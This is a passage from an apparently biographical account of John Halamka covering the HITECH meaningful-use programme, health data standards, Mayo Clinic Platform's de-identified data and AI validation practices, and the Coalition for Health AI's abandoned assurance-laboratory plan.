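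Adoption is also a limited measure of success. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier research and finds fairly strong evidence that EHRs improve safety, but no sign that reaching meaningful use changed hospitals' spending per patient.

Data exchange lagged badly. The HIT Standards Committee's *Summary of the March 18, 2015 Meeting* (2015) reports that Stage 2 hospitals sent an electronic summary for an average of 36% of the patients they passed on to other care, and that large hospitals did so for 32%. A federal official told the committee that the programme's data couldn't show whether the summaries were useful to anyone. Arien Malec, who later succeeded Halamka together with Lisa Gallagher, blamed the law for separating policy from standards, so that policy was not limited to what was achievable.

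### Halamka's verdict

Halamka himself gave the harshest account in *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017), which called the spread of EHRs "miraculous" but said that "we lost the hearts and minds of clinicians". (Micky Tripathi ran the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative, which had supported the state committee.) A doctor with 12 minutes for a visit had to enter data for meaningful use, learn new billing codes, hand out privacy notices and persuade patients to use a portal. The rules dictated how clinicians used their EHRs as well as what they did with them, and certification took time that software companies could have spent on better design.

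They argued that the government had demanded data exchange without building what it depended on. The country had no common way to match patients, no national directory of electronic addresses and no single set of consent rules. The programme counted messages whether or not they helped a patient, so some organisations set up "dead letter boxes" and sent secure email to them.

Four former National Coordinators took a more favourable view in a companion article, printed just before Halamka and Tripathi's in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the Commonwealth Fund, whose president, David Blumenthal, was one of the four, they argued that nearly all hospitals and about 80% of office practices now used EHRs, though more work remained. Adler-Milstein, who did not share the coordinators' stake, said in a University of Michigan press release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2017) that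 the money might not feel well spent yet but would in a decade.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts but differ on whether the government should have waited for better tools. The adoption figures support the defenders on that question, because hospitals outside the scheme were still buying slowly. Halamka and Tripathi are more convincing on the detailed rules.

They are weakest on "information blocking", the charge that organisations deliberately withheld data. They dismissed it as a myth, citing their own long experience that data flow once technology, policy and business needs align. But by that reasoning, a hospital that gains by keeping its patients' data to itself has a business reason not to share, which is close to what the policymakers were complaining about.

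Halamka's view of what interoperability required had changed considerably. In 2006 he told senators that records weren't being exchanged because hospitals had not consistently adopted standards. In 2011, four of the five requirements he listed in a column for Healthcare Finance News were technical. In *The June 2015 HIT Standards Committee* (Halamka, 2015), he concluded that "interoperability doesn't happen when standards are named". It needed a business case, trust and governance, all of which NEHEN had in 1999.

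### The standards since then

The codes have lasted better than the programme they were part of. Halamka and Tripathi reported in 2017 that the industry had widely adopted SNOMED CT, LOINC and RxNorm. They also backed a newer standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It lets software request one part of a record over the web, such as the medication list, instead of a whole document.

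FHIR is now in routine use between large organisations. eHealth Exchange, a national network that began as a federal project, reports that in 2025 it introduced a bulk version of FHIR so that insurers could retrieve data on all their members at once. It also exchanges data under TEFCA, a federal framework of common rules for connecting separate networks. These rules address some of the trust and governance problems Halamka had described, though the network's own account of its progress doesn't show how often doctors find the records they need.

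The government has renamed meaningful use "Promoting Interoperability". Under the U.S. Code section *Health Information Technology Advisory Committee*, a single committee now covers both policy and standards, which ends the split that Malec criticised. *Adoption of Health Information Technologies by Area Socioeconomic Deprivation Among US Hospitals*, a 2025 study, found that in 2023 hospitals in the most deprived areas were still behind those in the least deprived on every function it measured, including data exchange.

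## Clinical AI and the data platform: from Boston to Mayo Clinic

### Machine learning in Boston

Halamka began moving into AI while he was still a CIO. On 1 May 2018, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (2018) opened a Health Technology Exploration Center and put him in charge. The center was to study deep learning (the kind of AI behind most image and speech recognition), remote care, voice assistants, internet-connected devices and blockchain.

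The following March the hospital joined a much larger group, which had 35,000 employees according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *BIDMC is Now Part of Beth Israel Lahey Health* (2019). Halamka was executive director of the new group's Exploration Center. By then Manu Tandon was the hospital's CIO, so Halamka had handed over the daily running of its systems, although Mayo's profile lists him as CIO until 2019.

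That year Amazon gave the hospital a grant worth up to $2 million for machine learning, according to the Daily Herald's *Amazon gives AI to hospital in tech's latest health push*. Most of the projects were about paperwork and scheduling. AWS's *Improving Patient Care with Machine Learning At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, describes a model that searched scanned documents for a patient's surgical consent form and filed it in the EHR. If it found no form, a signal appeared on the record and a nurse followed up. Another model predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so staff could contact them beforehand.

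Halamka's biggest claim was that a scheduling system had raised the capacity of the hospital's 41 operating rooms by 30%. Engineers from the hospital and Amazon analysed records of operations going back to the 1980s and spent two years building the system. Halamka told the Daily Herald that surgeons usually booked an hour for an appendectomy, but that data on similar patients might show that a young, healthy person needed only 25 minutes.

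That is about what 12 extra rooms would have added, but the claim relies on his word. AWS gives no figure for the gain, and neither the Daily Herald nor Healthcare Dive cites an independent evaluation. The appendectomy example shows where spare time might come from, but not how much the hospital recovered. Booking too little time also delays later patients.

Halamka and the writer Paul Cerrato described these projects in *Reinventing Clinical Decision Support* (2020). Its preface, which Halamka posted on his blog, cites an estimate that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. Halamka and Cerrato thought machine learning could replace some of the pointless alerts in existing software with advice tailored to the patient. They also conceded that the evidence on whether commercial decision support improved patients' health was mixed.

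Halamka often explains his interest in clinical AI through his wife's breast cancer, diagnosed in 2011. In the Becker's Hospital Review article *Mayo Clinic Platform leader Dr. John Halamka is turning 'healthcare data into wisdom'*, he recalled asking her whether she would have taken tamoxifen, a preventive drug that brings on menopause, if an algorithm with 84 inputs had predicted the disease when she was 45. She said she would. Building such an algorithm would take the records of a great many past patients, which Mayo had.

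### Why Mayo, and what he means by a platform

Halamka had advised start-ups for years and thought hospitals were painfully slow to work with. In a run of December 2019 blog posts ending with *A Look Back at 2019*, he wrote that approvals alone could delay a pilot by six months, and that some academic medical centers took 18 months to formalise a trial project. He wanted to build an "innovation factory" that would do the legal, technical and privacy work once and reuse it for each company.

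Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, wanted something similar. In CXOTalk's *Data and AI Improve Patient Outcomes at the Mayo Clinic* (2024), Halamka said Farrugia had asked what it would take to spread a new idea in 18 hours instead of 18 years. He told Kula, in the Mayo magazine article *Platform Powers Answers*, that other organisations talked about taking risks but Mayo "really stood behind it". The Star Tribune's *Mayo Clinic calls up physician from the farm for 'platform' project* (2019) calls him the Platform's first president. Clark Otley, a Mayo doctor, had been running it on an interim basis.

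Halamka defines a platform as a combination of technology, policy and process. Technology includes data standards, security controls and the interfaces programs use to exchange data. Policy sets who may do what, and for what purpose. Process covers people and workflow. By this definition, a USB stick is not a platform, because it moves files between computers without any agreement about what the files contain or who may read them.

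His favourite example is Mayo's Plummer Building, which opened in 1928 with conveyor belts and pneumatic tubes that carried patients' files between departments. Henry Plummer, the doctor who designed the system, also specified the paper and ink and set strict rules for creating and storing records.

### How an outside developer uses the data

When Halamka arrived, Mayo had 30 petabytes of clinical data and a partnership with Google, according to Mayo Clinic Platform. A start-up with good engineers usually has no patient records to build on. His interviews and talks describe roughly these steps for letting it use Mayo's:

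1. Mayo converts its records to OMOP, a standard layout for health data, so that a program written for one hospital's records can run on another's.
2. Software removes names and other identifying details from tables, doctors' notes, images and genetic data. It also deals with contextual clues, which Souers, in *Dr. John D. Halamka Keynote Address*, lists as geography, job roles and life events.
3. Brad Malin, an outside specialist in de-identification, certifies the result.
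4. Mayo puts the data in a sealed area of Google's cloud and keeps the key.
5. The developer works inside that area. It can build a model there or test one it already has, and later sell the product, but it can't take the records away.

K Health, for example, had built an algorithm for sorting patients with high blood pressure by urgency, using data from Israeli patients. It then used Mayo's data to get a better picture of its American patients.

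Mayo's patients come mostly from the Midwest, Arizona and Florida, so Halamka recruited other hospital groups. Mercy, based in St. Louis, was the first, and hospitals in Brazil, Israel and Canada joined in May 2023. Kula puts the combined total at 40 million patient records. Each partner keeps its data in its own cloud, under its own key.

A developer can use the partners' data in two ways. It can send the same question to each hospital, such as how many patients with diabetes take atorvastatin and have muscle pain, and add up the answers. It can also send its algorithm to a partner, for example in Brazil, which runs it on local patients' data and reports how well it worked. The developer can then adjust the algorithm inside the partner's cloud.

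Federated learning is more ambitious. Each hospital trains a copy of one model on its own patients' data and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The coordinator combines these changes and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats many times. The final model is trained on data from all the hospitals' patients, but no hospital sees another's records.

Halamka (2020) used the term in *Digital Health Frontier Blog* for Mayo's deal with nference, a data analysis company. But four years later he told CXOTalk about shared queries and local adjustment, neither of which involves training a model jointly. When he calls the network "federated", he seems to mean mainly that the data stays where it is.

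### Testing a model before doctors use it

A model built in Minnesota may work badly in rural Georgia. The first step in validation is to run the model on patients whose data was not used to build it and compare its results with those of a trusted test. One Mayo algorithm uses a simple heart tracing, the kind a smartwatch records, to estimate how well the heart pumps. Mayo can check each estimate against an ultrasound scan.

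An average score can hide failures, so the testers also break down the results by type of patient. Halamka told CXOTalk about a Mayo tool for predicting death from heart disease that worked very well in patients with a body mass index below 31 and poorly in those above 35. Mayo therefore tells doctors not to use it for patients with an index above 31.

The test data needs checking too. Mayo's software checks for impossible entries, such as a patient aged 150 or one with three kidneys removed. At one partner, more than half of the information on patients' social circumstances was missing. Mayo's statisticians advised against running any model there that relied on this information, because the patients with missing data might be the poorest ones.

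After that, doctors try the product in their ordinary work and report whether its suggestions were reasonable. Mayo Clinic runs a programme called Solutions Studio that takes outside companies through this process and offers them access to other hospitals. Few models complete the process. In March 2024 Halamka said that Mayo had developed more than 200 algorithms and used about 30 of them in daily practice. Some had been through randomised trials, which can show whether a tool helps patients, whereas running a model on old records shows only whether it would have been accurate.

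Halamka thinks generative AI, which writes new text, is much harder to validate because the same question can produce a different answer each time. He gave CXOTalk the example of a published case of crushing chest pain. When asked for the diagnosis, a chatbot answered that it was a heart attack and recommended giving blood thinners immediately, which Halamka said would have killed the patient. When asked which diagnosis a doctor must not miss, it correctly named a tear in the aorta.

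Halamka expects doctors to treat AI as one more test result and to remain responsible for the decision. He and Cerrato write in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* that Mayo reviews every clinical AI tool before staff may use it. In urgent or critical cases, a qualified person must review a complex tool's output before anyone acts on it.

But the same column gives a generous account of Stanford's ChatEHR, which summarises patients' charts. It reports that the Stanford team found "only" 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary. That averages more than two errors per summary, which doesn't sound reassuring for a document a doctor may read in place of the chart.

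### Is the data really private?

Removing a patient's name doesn't always hide who the patient is. Someone who knows the patient, or who has another database to compare, may be able to identify them from the combination of a rare disease, an unusual job and a small town.

Halamka's main reply, which he gave to Kula, is that Mayo's data is "99.6% de-identified" and that the previous best was about 80%. He didn't say what the percentage measures. If it is the share of identifying details that the software catches, the software misses four in every thousand. A collection of a billion notes with one such detail in each would still contain four million of them. No one can work out from the figure how likely it is that a determined person could identify a particular patient.

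The sealed environment is better protection because a company that can't copy the records can't easily match them against other databases, and Mayo can cut off its access. Halamka also argues that spreading data over many hospitals and clouds gives attackers a smaller target. He is only partly right, because this creates more places to break into, though each break-in would expose fewer people.

Consent is a harder problem for Mayo. Lisbeth Shaw, a CXOTalk viewer, pointed out that patients had agreed to let Mayo use their information for research and altruistic purposes, and asked how they would react to learning that it made money. Halamka replied that Mayo never sells the data, that its privacy notice explains the use of anonymised records, and that patients can opt out at any time. About 3,000 of 10 million patients had opted out.

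That is 0.03%, which could mean that nearly everyone approves or that hardly anyone has read the notice. Without a survey of what patients know, it is weak evidence of consent. "Never sell" is also narrower than it sounds. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the Platform contracts with companies for the use of its de-identified data, and in his first week Halamka was considering subscriptions, licences and shares in companies as sources of income. Mayo doesn't hand over copies of the data for money, but it does business by giving companies access to it. Patients may well accept that, though it is what Shaw was asking about.

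### The Coalition for Health AI

Halamka also wanted rules that would apply outside Mayo. He dates the start of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to September 2021, when six organisations met to discuss national guidelines. CHAI set up a formal board on 4 March 2024 and named him as a co-founder and the board's chair (CHAI, 2024). He was still chair in February 2025, when CHAI announced a new director.

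CHAI's best-known idea came from *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) argued that there was plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no public, nationwide way to apply it. They proposed a network of laboratories, run jointly by public and private bodies, that would test models and share reports on their performance. The nine authors included two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Micky Tripathi, by then National Coordinator for health IT.

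Halamka and Cerrato (2024) write in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that the laboratories would measure a model's accuracy and bias, check how it worked for different groups of patients, and study how usable it was. They would also simulate what would happen if a hospital with limited staff acted on the model's output, and keep monitoring the model after installation. CHAI would leave the testing to the laboratories, but Halamka told CXOTalk that it would probably help choose and audit them, and publish the results in a national registry.

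He justified all this by arguing that doctors won't use a product if nobody will tell them what data it was built on or whom it works for. He compared the results to the label on a mattress. Hospitals could do their own testing, but small ones couldn't afford it.

Halamka told Reader (2024), a Politico reporter, that major universities would probably host the laboratories. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that several of the likely reviewers had their own programmes for developing AI companies, whose products could compete with the ones under review. Mayo fits that description, since its accelerator had taken in about 40 start-ups by then. Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine in San Diego, also objected, preferring government-regulated clinical trials at several sites.

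Halamka replied that CHAI would charge members on a sliding scale so that smaller firms could afford the laboratories. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, invited start-ups to join, said that small rural hospitals could become laboratories too, and argued that testing on old data would cost less than trials. These answers addressed price and membership more than conflicts of interest. Halamka had already accepted the principle behind Yoo's complaint. In his article with Cerrato, he called laboratories run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons", and an academic hospital with 200 algorithms of its own is also a large AI developer.

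Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a meeting in October 2024 at which CHAI members were still asking who would pay for the tests and how laboratories would disclose conflicts. CHAI dropped the plan for the laboratories early in 2025 without settling these questions. Anderson, who now calls the laboratories a misstep, said hospitals cared more about monitoring the AI tools they had already installed. He said one well-funded hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to monitor a handful of models.

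The strongest official attack came in October 2025, months after the plan had collapsed. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the health department, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. Their superior, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. Anderson replied that CHAI "has no regulatory mission or role" and that its work was voluntary.

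Anderson was right about the law. O'Neill told Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority, which is hard to reconcile with his article. O'Neill's better argument, which Gizmodo quotes, was that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors for analysis. A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice if hospitals refuse to buy untested products. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, but Anderson said no hospitals or clinics did.

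Testing is still needed. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (December 2026) reported Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work. Several states are now setting up "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out these tools.

### The Platform in 2026

Farrugia set Halamka a target of reaching four billion people by the end of his presidency. CXOTalk's biography, *Dr. John Halamka*, reports that the Platform's "tools and solutions" reached 45 million people in 2023. The Innovation Group's *John D. Halamka, M.D., M.S* gives a figure of 53 million for 2024, and a later biography for a radiation oncology meeting gives more than 54 million.

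None of the three defines "reached". It could mean patients whose doctors used a Platform tool, everyone registered at a hospital that bought one, or an even broader group. The numbers therefore don't show how many people were treated, let alone helped. For comparison, Kula counts 26,000 patients in Mayo's hospital-at-home programme, one of the Platform's most mature services.

The Platform has kept adding partners and products. In June 2026, Mayo and Microsoft announced plans for an advanced medical model to support diagnosis and treatment planning (Olsen, 2026, *Mayo's latest AI bet*). In July, the Platform_Connect network added data from Einstein Hospital Israelita in Brazil (Pennic, 2026, *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita Partner to Expand Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect*). In September, Mayo admitted 12 companies to a new multiyear accelerator (Pennic, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform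 Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*).

In November 2026 Mayo launched a decision support chat tool resembling the service Halamka proposed in 2008. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) report in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that it covers more than 35 specialties. Pennic reports that Mayo updates it daily with new trial results, guidelines and drug warnings, and that it is open to Mayo's clinicians and to outside organisations in the Platform's provider programmes. Gelareh Zadeh, the Platform's distinguished chief medical officer, said it "does not replace clinical judgment".

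The tool uses generative AI, so it has the weakness Halamka described in 2024. Its citations let a doctor check what it wrote, but they are less useful for spotting a diagnosis it left out.

### Title and honours

Halamka's full title is Dwight and Dian Diercks President of Mayo Clinic Platform. It is a named version of the job he has held since 2020. Mayo Clinic's *John D. Halamka, M.D., M.S* has the dates of his main honours and named posts:

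| Year | Honour or post |
|---|---|
| 2011 | One of the "50 Most Influential Technologists of the Past 50 Years", from the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS) |
| 2015 | HIMSS Lifetime Achievement Award |
| 2016 | Endowed Professor of International Healthcare Innovation, Harvard Medical School |
| 2018 | Hall of fame for chief information officers |
| 2020 | Election to the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US on health policy |
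| 2021 | Michael D. Brennan, M.D., President's Strategic Initiative Professor, Mayo Clinic |
| 2024 | Dwight and Dian Diercks President, Mayo Clinic Platform |

Mayo Clinic Platform's *John D. Halamka, M.D., M.S* also dates his National Academy membership to 2020 and credits him with 15 books. Kula writes that Halamka left an endowed Harvard professorship he had held for 25 years, but he had held the chair only since 2016.
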